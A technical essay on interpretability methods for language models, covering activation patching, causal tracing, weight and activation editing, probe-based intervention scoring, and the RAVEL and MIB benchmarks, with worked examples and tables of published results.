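The change in language distorts the test of *X* only if later layers use the language to work out the continent. If they partly infer "Asia" from "Japanese", some of the effect on *Y* came through the language, and the researcher will overestimate the role of *X*. She could test this by finding a patch that changes only the language and checking whether the answer about the continent changes. Even a lack of visible side effects doesn't prove that the whole effect came through *X*, since a patch might change a second variable that affects the continent answer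 and nothing else she measured.

A more general difficulty arises when the object of the intervention is a whole and the claim concerns its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, discuss Carl Craver's proposal that a part contributes to the behaviour of a whole if changing either one changes the other. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when someone touches it. The movement consists of events in its cells, including a release of potassium ions and a fall in pressure. They argue as follows:

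1. The movement can't change unless at least one of the underlying events changes.
2. Anything that causes a change in the movement therefore also causes a change in at least one of those events.
3. The movement and the events that make it up are not cause and effect, because they are a whole and its parts.
4. A touch must therefore affect the movement and the underlying event along separate causal paths, so it is not an intervention on the movement alone.

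Bert Leuridan rejects the third step and accepts that wholes and parts cause each other, but most philosophers in this debate find the resulting causal loops too strange. Woodward later relaxed his definition so that an intervention may change a variable together with whatever makes it up. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel object in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* that this does not help to identify the parts, because experimenters would have to know which parts make up the behaviour before they could tell whether the relaxed definition applied.

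They propose a further constraint, horizontal surgicality. Roughly, an intervention may act on several levels at once, but it must directly target only one variable on each. In their example, an amplifier has two transistors whose separate gains make up its overall gain. Adjusting only the first transistor changes one variable on the lower level and one on the upper level. Turning up both transistors would also change the overall gain but wouldn't show what either transistor contributes.

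Patching a full vector is like turning up both transistors, since it changes every direction in the vector. Patching a single direction could meet the constraint if that direction corresponds to one variable the model uses. Baumgartner and colleagues assume that researchers already know the sensible variables, which is reasonable for transistors, but in a neural network, finding them is usually the purpose of the experiment.

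Krickel argues elsewhere that accounts based on fat-handedness fail to define what makes a part relevant, and she prefers one based on causal relations between components and temporal stages of the whole. For patching, we need only the simpler premise that nobody can change a layer's state without changing some of the numbers in it.

### Weighing the effect and the damage together

One hypothesis is that the patch works through the specific mechanism the researcher has in mind, and the other is that it works by general disruption. The following probabilities are invented.

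| Result | Specific mechanism | General disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Broad patch: large target effect | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Broad patch: heavy damage, given that effect | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Broad patch: both results | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Narrow patch: large target effect | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Narrow patch: low damage, given that effect | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Narrow patch: both results | 0.56 | 0.02 |

For the broad patch, the likelihood ratio is 0.72/0.72 = 1. The large effect slightly favours the specific mechanism, the heavy damage slightly favours general disruption, and the two cancel out. A researcher who began with 50% confidence in the specific mechanism should still have 50%, despite the damage.

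For the narrow patch, the ratio is 0.56/0.02 = 28, which would raise her confidence from 50% to about 97%. Someone who started at 10% would end at about 76%. A narrow patch is unlikely to cause a large effect by disruption, and if it does, it will probably also damage other behaviour.

The damage probabilities in the table are conditional on the effect because the two results are not independent. Most narrow patches that merely disrupt a model do very little. Suppose that 80% of all such patches cause low damage, but only 10% of those with a large target effect do. Multiplying the 0.2 probability of a large effect by 0.8 instead of 0.1 would give 0.16 instead of 0.02, and would lower the ratio from 28 to 3.5.

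The broad patch would be more informative if the researcher counted only switches to the source answer as an effect. If general disruption produces such switches with probability 0.02 rather than 0.8, and the other numbers stay the same, the ratio rises from 1 to 40. She would then have strong evidence against general disruption but still no evidence for *u* over *v*.

### Tracing facts through GPT

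Meng and colleagues made an influential attempt to localise factual recall with a method called causal tracing. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicted "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model usually stopped predicting "Seattle". In the third run, they kept the noise but restored the clean state at one layer and token, then measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

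On 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP contributions alone recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers hypothesised that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

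They also restored a clean state at the subject while holding the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. The restored states at the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those at higher layers lost little. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead made no comparable difference. This supports the claim that the effect of the early states depends on the MLPs that follow them.

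Some of the tracing, however, restored a window of adjacent layers together. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. At its peak, the joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15.

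They suggest two reasons. Restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from passing between the layers inside it, or several layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone. Measuring effects in probability can also inflate the joint effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five layers adds 1 to the logit of an answer that starts at 1%, with the other logits unchanged. One layer alone raises the probability by about 1.7 points, so the sum for five is about 8.4. Together they raise it by 59 points, although their contributions to the logit only add up. This can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% across the measures they tried.

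A peak found by patching a window of layers is therefore evidence about the whole window, not about the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small. Their results also depended on how they corrupted the input. When they swapped the subject for another landmark instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared.

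### Whether localisation predicts where editing works

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by editing weights. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to one MLP's weight matrix so that the model associates a subject with a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the tracing had found where the model stores facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at layers where the tracing effect for that fact is strong. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers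 it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Many facts seemed to lie outside the layers that engineers usually edit, yet ROME's average score exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last. The score is the share of the possible gain in probability that the new answer received. Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems. Tracing results were related to editing success in one of them, which they designed to resemble tracing, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the target. Even there, they found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

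This result shows that being able to change an answer by editing a site is poor evidence that the model normally stores the answer there. One plausible reason is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at layer 6 can supply a new answer even if the model would have recalled the old one at layer 18. The result doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong, and Hase and colleagues still consider it a reasonable way to localise information.

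Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with edits to activations when they studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*). Earlier work had trained classifiers to find 16 heads whose activations separate true from false answers, then steered the model at those heads. With that steering method, the chosen heads clearly outperformed random ones.

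Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best edit at each set of heads. The best edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across the model, but the best edits at 16 random heads often did too. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were just as effective alone. None of the five had activations that separated true from false answers well.

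The apparent advantage of the chosen heads thus came largely from the steering method. A search can find an edit that produces the desired behaviour at many sites, so it is likely to succeed whether or not the behaviour is localized there. Patching from a real source run gives the researcher less freedom, because the values come from that run and are not chosen to produce an answer. Wang and Veitch tested one concept in one model, and the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores.

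Engineers have usually edited MLPs, but *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that editing attention can also add new behaviour. Attention is harder to edit because it mixes information from several positions, which dilutes a change to what a head copies. The edits succeeded when they also changed where the head attends. The paper therefore treats MLPs as a reasonable default for editing, but not a requirement.

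### Interactions between components

Comparing a broad patch with its parts would be simple if every component contributed independently. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show what happens when the effect of one component depends on the others. Take two components, *A* and *B*, and let 1 stand for a component's clean value and 0 for its corrupted value. $Y_{10}$ is then the output when *A* is clean and *B* is corrupted. Restoring *A* in the corrupted run and breaking *A* in the clean run have these effects:

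$$\text{restore } A = Y_{10} - Y_{00}, \qquad \text{break } A = Y_{11} - Y_{01}$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{11} - Y_{01} - Y_{10} + Y_{00}$$

It is zero if *A* has the same effect whatever the state of *B*. Three simple networks show how it can differ. In an AND network, the behaviour needs both components. In an OR network, either is enough. In an additive network, each contributes half.

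| Network | Restore *A* | Break *A* | Interaction | Restore or break both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The broad patch on both components has the same full effect in all three networks, so its effect doesn't show which network is which. Patching one component at a time can also mislead. Restoring them one at a time misses both components of the AND network, and breaking them one at a time misses both components of the OR network, so *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends patching in both directions and comparing the components found in each. The AND case is one way for a window of layers to have a larger effect than the sum of its layers' separate effects.

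Interactions in real models can be large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as a circuit for this task. Replacing the outputs of those 26 heads with values from a prompt with other names lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 lowered it by only 3.68.

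The broader patch had the smaller effect because the role of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. Patching those heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched, because they had then been pushing the model towards the wrong name.

A strong interaction can also hide an important head. One head that copies the right name had the largest effect of any head, 2.575, when Vaidvanathan and colleagues restored it in the corrupted run. When they broke it in the clean run, its effect was only 0.294, the twelfth largest. A researcher who only broke heads one at a time might leave this one out.

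The size of an interaction depends on how far changing the prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the later computation is. Similar prompts make the first two smaller. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the head rankings from restoring and breaking had a correlation of 0.996. When three unrelated names replaced the originals, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

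However, using similar prompts can hide parts of a circuit. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the interactions nearly vanished, and so did the evidence for the circuit's induction heads. All four fell outside the top 26 heads because their contribution to this task consists almost entirely of interactions.

Redundancy is common in at least one very different network. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated internal features of a biological model in groups of three. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and larger in 0.14%.

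### Narrowing the patch

A broad patch is a good place to begin. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream first, then smaller components, and finally the connections between them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates a related search that starts at the output, finds the connections that matter, and works backwards through the components that feed them.

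Each way of narrowing tests a different claim:

- **By position:** patch "Paris" but not the other tokens, to test whether the information is at the city's name.
- **By head:** patch one attention head's output, to test whether that head supplies the information.
- **By path:** let the patched head affect only one later component and keep its other connections unchanged. This can separate a head that acts through the later component from one that acts on the output directly while the later component only amplifies or weakens the result.
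- **By subspace:** patch one direction in the vector and leave the rest alone, to test whether the model represents the continent separately from the language.

After each step, the researcher measures both the target effect and the damage again.

| After narrowing | Likely meaning | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Effect survives, damage falls | The smaller site carries what the target behaviour needs, and the damage came largely from the rest of the patch | Narrow further, or repeat on new prompts |
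| Effect and damage both survive | The behaviours share this part, one depends on the other, or the patch is still too broad | Narrow by path or subspace |
| Effect disappears, damage survives | This part serves other behaviour, and the target effect came from elsewhere | Patch the rest of the original site |
| Effect and damage both disappear | The mechanism lies elsewhere in the original site, or several parts share the work | Patch the rest, then combinations of parts |

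The first pattern is the best evidence for a specific mechanism, as in the likelihood example. It is not conclusive for a subspace, because a direction can produce the right answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The last pattern is the easiest to misread. A researcher who drops every part that has no effect alone may discard all the components of an AND network when restoring parts, or of an OR network when breaking them. Backup components add to the problem because they can make up for a lost contribution, by about 70% in a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

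Patching the rest of the original site helps to separate these cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that replacing the full vector at "Paris" changes the continent in 90% of cases and the language in 85%, while patching only the direction *u* changes the continent in 75% and the language in 6%. If patching everything except *u* changes the continent in only 12% of cases, then *u* carries most of the information used to answer the continent question. If it changes the continent in 88%, the rest of the vector can also determine the answer, so the researcher can't claim that the continent is only in *u*.

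If the two patches instead change the continent in 10% and 15% of cases, while the full vector does so in 90%, neither part is enough on its own. She could try dividing the vector in other ways, but until she finds a part that is enough on its own, she can claim only that the vector as a whole carries the continent.

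## Scoring an intervention by what it changes in the network's representations

A researcher who has narrowed her patch to a single direction can check the altered vector for side effects before the model produces an answer. The vector for "Paris" should now encode "Asia" and still encode "French". Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the intended property, here the continent, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties, such as the language. An incomplete edit might leave the answer unchanged even if the model uses the continent, and an edit that also changes the language might change the answer for that reason alone.

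### Validation probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To build one for grammatical number, they collect sentences with singular and plural subjects, record the network's vector for each, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, while an MLP probe can also pick up nonlinear patterns.

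In causal probing, researchers use such a probe to decide how to change the activations. They might alter a vector until the probe classifies a singular subject as plural, then let the network continue. The same probe can't judge the result, because they chose the change to alter its output. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) therefore uses separate validation probes trained on different sentences. One predicts the target property, and another predicts a property that the intervention should leave unchanged.

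Properties are often correlated in ordinary text, so a probe for one can rely partly on the other and make an intervention appear to have a side effect that did not occur. To prevent this, Canby and colleagues removed sentences from the validation probes' training data until the two properties were independent. They left the correlations in the training data for the probes that guide the interventions, because researchers can't always remove such correlations in practice.

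### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

A validation probe gives a probability for each value of a property. Canby and colleagues compare two such distributions, *P* and *Q*, by their total variation distance:

$$\delta(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Let $\hat{P}_Z$ be the probe's distribution for the target property *Z* after the intervention, and $P^*_Z$ the distribution that a perfect intervention would produce. If the aim is to replace one value with another, then

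$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}_Z, P^*_Z)$$

For a change from singular to plural, $P^*_Z$ assigns plural a probability of 1, so completeness is the probability that the probe assigns to plural.

Other interventions try to erase a property. A perfect erasure should leave the probe with equal probabilities for all *k* values, and the formula needs a correction to keep the score between 0 and 1:

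$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}_Z, P^*_Z)$$

If the probe still assigns 90% probability to singular and 10% to plural after an attempted erasure, the distance from an even split is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2.

Selectivity compares the probe's distributions for another property *j* before and after the intervention:

$$\text{selectivity}_j = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}_j, P_j)}{m}, \qquad m = \max(1 - \min P_j,\ \max P_j)$$

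Here *m* is the largest distance the distribution could have moved. If it shifts from 80–20 to 50–50, the distance is 0.3, *m* is 0.8, and selectivity is 0.625. If there are several other properties, selectivity is the average over them.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness *C* and selectivity *S*:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness near 0. The harmonic mean of the two scores is therefore near 0, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.5.

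### Subject-verb agreement in BERT

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, a language model from 2018 that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock". The target property is the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The distractor is "keys", the noun just before the gap, whose number should not affect the verb.

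The sentences came from a collection of more than a million Wikipedia sentences. Canby and colleagues used 40% to train the validation probes, 40% to train the intervention probes and 20% for testing. About 83% of the sentences had no distractor, so they could not contribute to selectivity. All the interventions changed BERT's vector at the gap.

Two of the methods are designed to erase the subject's grammatical number. INLP trains a series of linear classifiers and removes the directions they use, while RLACE searches for a small subspace whose removal prevents a linear classifier from predicting the number. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers but moves the vector across their boundaries, so that singular becomes plural. The remaining three, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, use the gradient of an MLP probe to find a limited change to the vector that makes the probe predict the opposite number.

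Each method has a setting for its strength. The table gives the final-layer scores at the strength with the highest reliability.

| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replace | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replace | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Replace | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Replace | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erase | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
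| RLACE | Erase | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM and INLP have fairly similar reliability, but FGSM usually changes the subject's number and also disturbs the distractor's, while INLP mostly spares the distractor's number but leaves much of the subject's in place. If BERT still predicted the right verb after INLP, a researcher could not conclude that it does not use the subject's number. She also could not be sure that the change to the subject caused a wrong prediction after FGSM. She therefore needs separate scores for the intended change and the side effect, because she cannot tell from reliability alone which problem she has.

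The ranking also depends on the layer. The three gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode the relevant properties more linearly in its later layers.

They then let BERT choose a verb from the altered final-layer vectors and measured how far its accuracy fell from 98.6%. The gradient-based methods reduced accuracy most at strengths above the one that gave the highest reliability. At those strengths they were almost perfectly complete but much less selective. Choosing the strength with the largest behavioural effect would therefore have disturbed the distractor more than necessary.

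Selective interventions can still have strong effects. AlterRep, the most reliable method in that layer, reduced BERT's accuracy to nearly zero at most strengths. Guessing between two verb forms would be right half the time, so BERT must have been choosing the opposite form, as it should if AlterRep had reversed the subject's number. At high strengths, the gradient-based methods could lower accuracy just as far, so a researcher could not tell them apart from AlterRep by accuracy alone.

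### The same scores on Llama and Pythia

BERT is small and old, and subject-verb agreement is a simple task. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They also introduced a method called HDMI, which doesn't need a probe to choose its direction. To change a subject from singular to plural, it moves the final-layer vector in the direction that raises the logit of "run" relative to that of "runs". Their results on the Wikipedia sentences include the following:

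| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-70M | FGSM | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

FGSM was fairly complete and unselective on BERT, but incomplete and almost perfectly selective on Pythia. AlterRep's selectivity fell from 0.72 on BERT to 0.32 on Pythia. A good score on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will be precise on another, so researchers should score the method again on the model they are studying.

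HDMI had the highest reliability on these sentences, but not on every task. Khorasani and colleagues also used CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tests. On one of these tests with Llama, HDMI scored 1.00 for completeness but 0.47 for selectivity, while FGSM scored 0.92 and 1.00.

Some of the perfect selectivity scores may be uninformative. All four methods scored 1.00 for selectivity on CausalGym's test of gender agreement in both models. For CausalGym, the property that should stay unchanged was the type of the most recent preposition, but an example prompt from this test, "John walked because", contains no preposition. If the other prompts also lack prepositions, the probe could only output "none", and an intervention could have done a lot of damage without lowering the score.

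HDMI's high completeness is also less surprising than it looks, because the final-layer vector determines the next word, and pushing that vector towards "run" may well change the output of a probe for plural subjects too. A changed verb would not show that the model normally uses the subject's number, because HDMI is designed to change the verb. Khorasani and colleagues scored the altered vectors only with validation probes, not by the model's output.

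### Cause and isolation in RAVEL

RAVEL, the benchmark behind the Paris example, measures similar qualities without a separate classifier. Huang and colleagues ask the model about each attribute after the intervention and treat its answers as the readings. For a feature *F* that supposedly encodes attribute *A*, they define two scores:

- **Cause:** the share of prompts about *A* on which the answer switches to the source entity's value.
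- **Iso:** the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer stays correct for the base entity, averaged over all the other attributes.

$$\text{Disentangle} = \frac{\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}}{2}$$

The benchmark covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each. Huang and colleagues split the data in two ways, to test features on entities or prompt wordings absent from training. They intervened on Llama 2 7B at the last token of the entity's name.

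Replacing the full vector there gave a Disentangle score of 40.5% on new entities and 39.5% on new wordings. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace so that patching it produces the source entity's value. DAS scored 56.5% and 57.3%. A multi-task version, which also trains the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged, scored 60.1% and 65.6%, the best results in the comparison.

If the model answers every test prompt correctly to begin with, an intervention that does nothing scores 100% on Iso and at least 50% on Disentangle. Replacing the full vector scored below this baseline on Disentangle, and even the best method scored only 10 to 16 points above it. Patching larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

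### The causal-variable track of MIB

Mueller and colleagues built part of RAVEL into MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In MIB's causal-variable track, a researcher starts with a small causal model of how the network might solve a task, then matches each variable to a feature in the network. The benchmark makes the same intervention on the causal model and the network and checks whether their outputs agree.

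For addition, the causal model might contain a variable for carrying the one. In 17 + 25, this variable is 1. In 30 + 47, it is 0. Replacing the 1 with the 0 while leaving everything else alone should make the causal model answer 32 instead of 42. If patching the matching feature also makes the language model answer 32, the pair counts as a success. For a set *D* of base prompts *b* and source prompts *c*, the score is interchange intervention accuracy:

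$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[H_{X \leftarrow c}(b) = N_{F \leftarrow c}(b)\right]$$

*H* is the causal model, *N* is the network, and *X* and *F* are the matched variable and feature. Each term in the sum is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The score covers both the intended effect and the side effects of an intervention, because the causal model specifies which answers should change and which should stay the same.

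For the RAVEL task, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute under test and half about another one. An intervention that does nothing gets the second half right, and one that swaps the whole city gets the first half right, so the baseline is about 50%. It is somewhat higher for continents because two cities often share a continent, in which case no change is needed. The table shows each method's score at its best layer.

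| Method | Model | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Gemma 2 2B | 84 | 67 | 70 |
| DAS | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 61 | 66 |
| Selected neurons | Gemma 2 2B | 65 | 64 | 57 |
| Selected neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 61 | 59 |
| Full vector | Gemma 2 2B | 64 | 57 | 56 |
| Full vector | Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | 53 | 58 |

"Neurons" here means individual numbers in the vector. Mueller and colleagues also tested features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a vector as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Across the benchmark's tasks, these features were generally no better than neurons. Even the best evidence for the carry variable was weak. DAS reached 66% at its best layer in Llama, compared with 46% for the full vector, and the Gemma results were at chance.

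Later methods have improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains in the causal-variable track from low-dimensional and nonlinear feature extraction, though only one team entered that track. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by the region of activation space they fall in. Using only the centres of these regions as features, its method scored 86 for continent, 59 for country and 64 for language on the benchmark's validation data. The method was often competitive with supervised ones, although its features do not use attribute labels. Country remains difficult for all of these methods.

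The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) matched supervised alignment on MIB when both had the same data and training budget. It takes the expected answer from the model's own output on the source prompt, so it doesn't need correct answers for training and can be used to study cases where the model is wrong. MIB keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly. The method uses linear subspaces, partly because a successful match is weaker evidence when the mapping is nonlinear. A sufficiently flexible mapping could do some of the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, so a higher score from a nonlinear method is not always stronger evidence about the mechanism.

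### If the country changes, should the continent change?

A city's country usually determines its continent. Suppose a patch changes the country of Paris from France to Japan, and the model then places Paris in Asia. This lowers RAVEL's Iso score, because the continent was not the target. MIB's causal model treats country and continent as separate, unlinked variables, so changing the country should leave the continent as Europe.

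Benchmarks for model editing can require the opposite. Huang and colleagues contrast RAVEL with RippleEdits and MQuAKE, which test whether an edit to one fact also changes the facts that follow from it. An engineer who edits a model to place Paris in Japan would also want it to place Paris in Asia, so the answer "Europe" would count as a failure.

The right test depends on the claim. In this invented example, a researcher patches a direction for the country, using pairs of cities that differ in country, continent and language. The country switches in 90% of cases, the continent in 80% and the language in 5%. In the remaining cases, the answer does not change. The last column averages the share of correct results for continent and language.

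| Claim about the direction | Continent should | Language should | Correct on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries the country, and the model stores the continent separately | Stay | Stay | (20 + 95) / 2 = 57.5% |
| It carries the country, and later layers work out the continent from it | Switch | Stay | (80 + 95) / 2 = 87.5% |
| It carries the city's identity | Switch | Switch | (80 + 5) / 2 = 42.5% |

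The same patch looks poor, good or very poor depending on what the researcher said it would do. With Muratore and Mathis's method, the researcher writes down the expected changes in advance, as a rule for the answer each intervention should produce. For RAVEL, the rule is to take the source's answer if the prompt asks about the target attribute and otherwise keep the base run's answer. A researcher who expected the continent to change with the country could write a different rule.

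If an intervention changes a city's country from France to Italy, the continent should remain Europe whether the model stores it separately or works it out from the country. A switch to "Africa" would be a fault in either case. Pairs of cities on different continents can distinguish between these two possibilities, so it helps to report their results separately from those for pairs on the same continent.

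Huang and colleagues found links between attributes in Llama 2 that logical entailment does not fully explain. They could separate language from continent, but even the multi-task method failed to separate country from language or latitude from longitude. Latitude does not entail longitude, though both have the same range of possible answers. Huang and colleagues describe the resulting changes as "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects".

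The model may store country and language in the same part of the vector, or later layers may compute the language from the country. In the second case, DAS could identify the country's subspace as the one for language. The multi-task version should reject that subspace because it also changes the country, but if the vector holds no separate language feature, no better subspace exists. A low Iso score can therefore result from how the model represents these attributes rather than from a poor choice of subspace.

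### What the scores can miss

Validation probes are trained on ordinary activations, so their predictions may be wrong for altered ones. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack were designed to fool classifiers, and a change that fools the probe guiding the attack might also fool a validation probe trained for the same property, even if BERT still treats the subject as singular. Completeness would then be too high. However, task damage generally rose with completeness, so BERT's behaviour changed along with the probe's predictions. This suggests that fooled probes don't fully explain the high completeness scores.

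Erasing a subject's grammatical number may produce an off-distribution activation, because no English sentence has a subject without number. INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, but their completeness scores were 0.33 and 1.00, respectively. Canby and colleagues think the lack of natural examples of an erased property may explain much of this gap. INLP's low score might be partly due to a probe's erratic output on an unfamiliar vector, rather than to remaining information about number that BERT could still use.

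The choice of validation probe also affects the scores. With linear probes instead of MLPs, the two erasure methods appeared more complete and less selective, but the ranking of the methods within each layer stayed the same. Comparisons between methods are therefore more trustworthy than any single score. The distractor probe was also fairly weak: it was right 88.4% of the time in the final layer, but about 81.5% of distractors in the test data were singular, so always answering "singular" would have done nearly as well.

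Averages can hide severe damage to one attribute. Each city in RAVEL has five attributes besides the target. Suppose a patch meant to change a city's country also always changes its language, but never changes the other four attributes. Its Iso score is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.80, and with a Cause score of 1, its Disentangle score is 0.90. A patch with the same Cause score that changes all five attributes in 20% of cases gets the same Iso and Disentangle scores. Researchers who claim that a feature excludes a particular attribute should report the score for that attribute, as well as the lowest score among all the attributes they tested.

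Selectivity also covers only the properties the researcher thought to include. Canby and colleagues tested one, the distractor's number. Their measure of task accuracy compared the probabilities of only two verb forms, such as "lock" and "locks". An intervention that reversed the subject's number and preserved the distractor's would get excellent scores on all their measures, even if it made an unrelated word such as "banana" the most likely word in the gap.

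## Measuring damage to other behaviour and weighing it against the target effect

An intervention can score extremely well on every test and still damage behaviour that nobody tested, so the damage researchers find depends on which other behaviours they test.

### Choosing control tasks

A control task measures side effects and plays no part in choosing the intervention. It is easy to use a task for both by mistake. For example, the multi-task version of DAS is trained to leave a city's other attributes unchanged, so its scores on those attributes are weak evidence about behaviour not covered by the training. A researcher could leave one attribute, such as the time zone, out of the training and use it as a control.

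The table gives possible controls for a patch that should change only a city's country.

| Control | Example | Damage it can reveal | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close task with the same input | The city's language | Loss of other information about the city | Disruption of recall about people or rivers |
| Close task with the same operation | The country where a person was born | Disruption of a step that many kinds of recall share | Loss of other information about cities |
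| Distant task | Sums or grammar | General disruption | Loss of related facts |
| Ordinary text | The next word in an encyclopaedia article | Broad shifts in the model's predictions | Changes in behaviour that the text never calls for |

The intervention must also act during the control task. A patch at a city's name does nothing on a prompt without a city, so perfect accuracy on plain sums would not be evidence that the patch is harmless. The researcher can put a city's name before each sum so that the patch acts while the model does arithmetic.

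Researchers can reuse the same suite of tasks distant from the target behaviour for every intervention, but such a suite alone can miss severe damage. When Canesse and colleagues added a refusal direction on every prompt, the model refused many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. An arithmetic test might have shown little of this damage. Averaging scores across tasks makes the problem worse, because a loss of 60 percentage points on one task in a suite of 20 lowers the average by only 3 points.

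Close tasks are more sensitive, but researchers also need distant ones to judge whether damage to a close task comes from general disruption.

### Off-target KL on ordinary text

Researchers can summarise the effect on ordinary text with the off-target KL. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

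where *N* is a set of neutral sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's probabilities for the next token after sentence *x*, without and with the intervention. The measure needs no answer key, but Sadeghi and Becker warn that two interventions with the same *K* need not disrupt a particular task equally.

One reason is that *K* is an average. An intervention that shifts each of 1,000 predictions by 0.01 has a *K* of 0.01, and so does one that shifts ten predictions by 1.0, a severe change, and leaves the other 990 untouched. Researchers should therefore report the largest shifts and high percentiles alongside the mean.

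The formula also gives little weight to tokens that the original model considered unlikely. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of a dangerous instruction's first token from 0.01% to 1% and scales down the other tokens' probabilities in proportion. The token is now 100 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.009.

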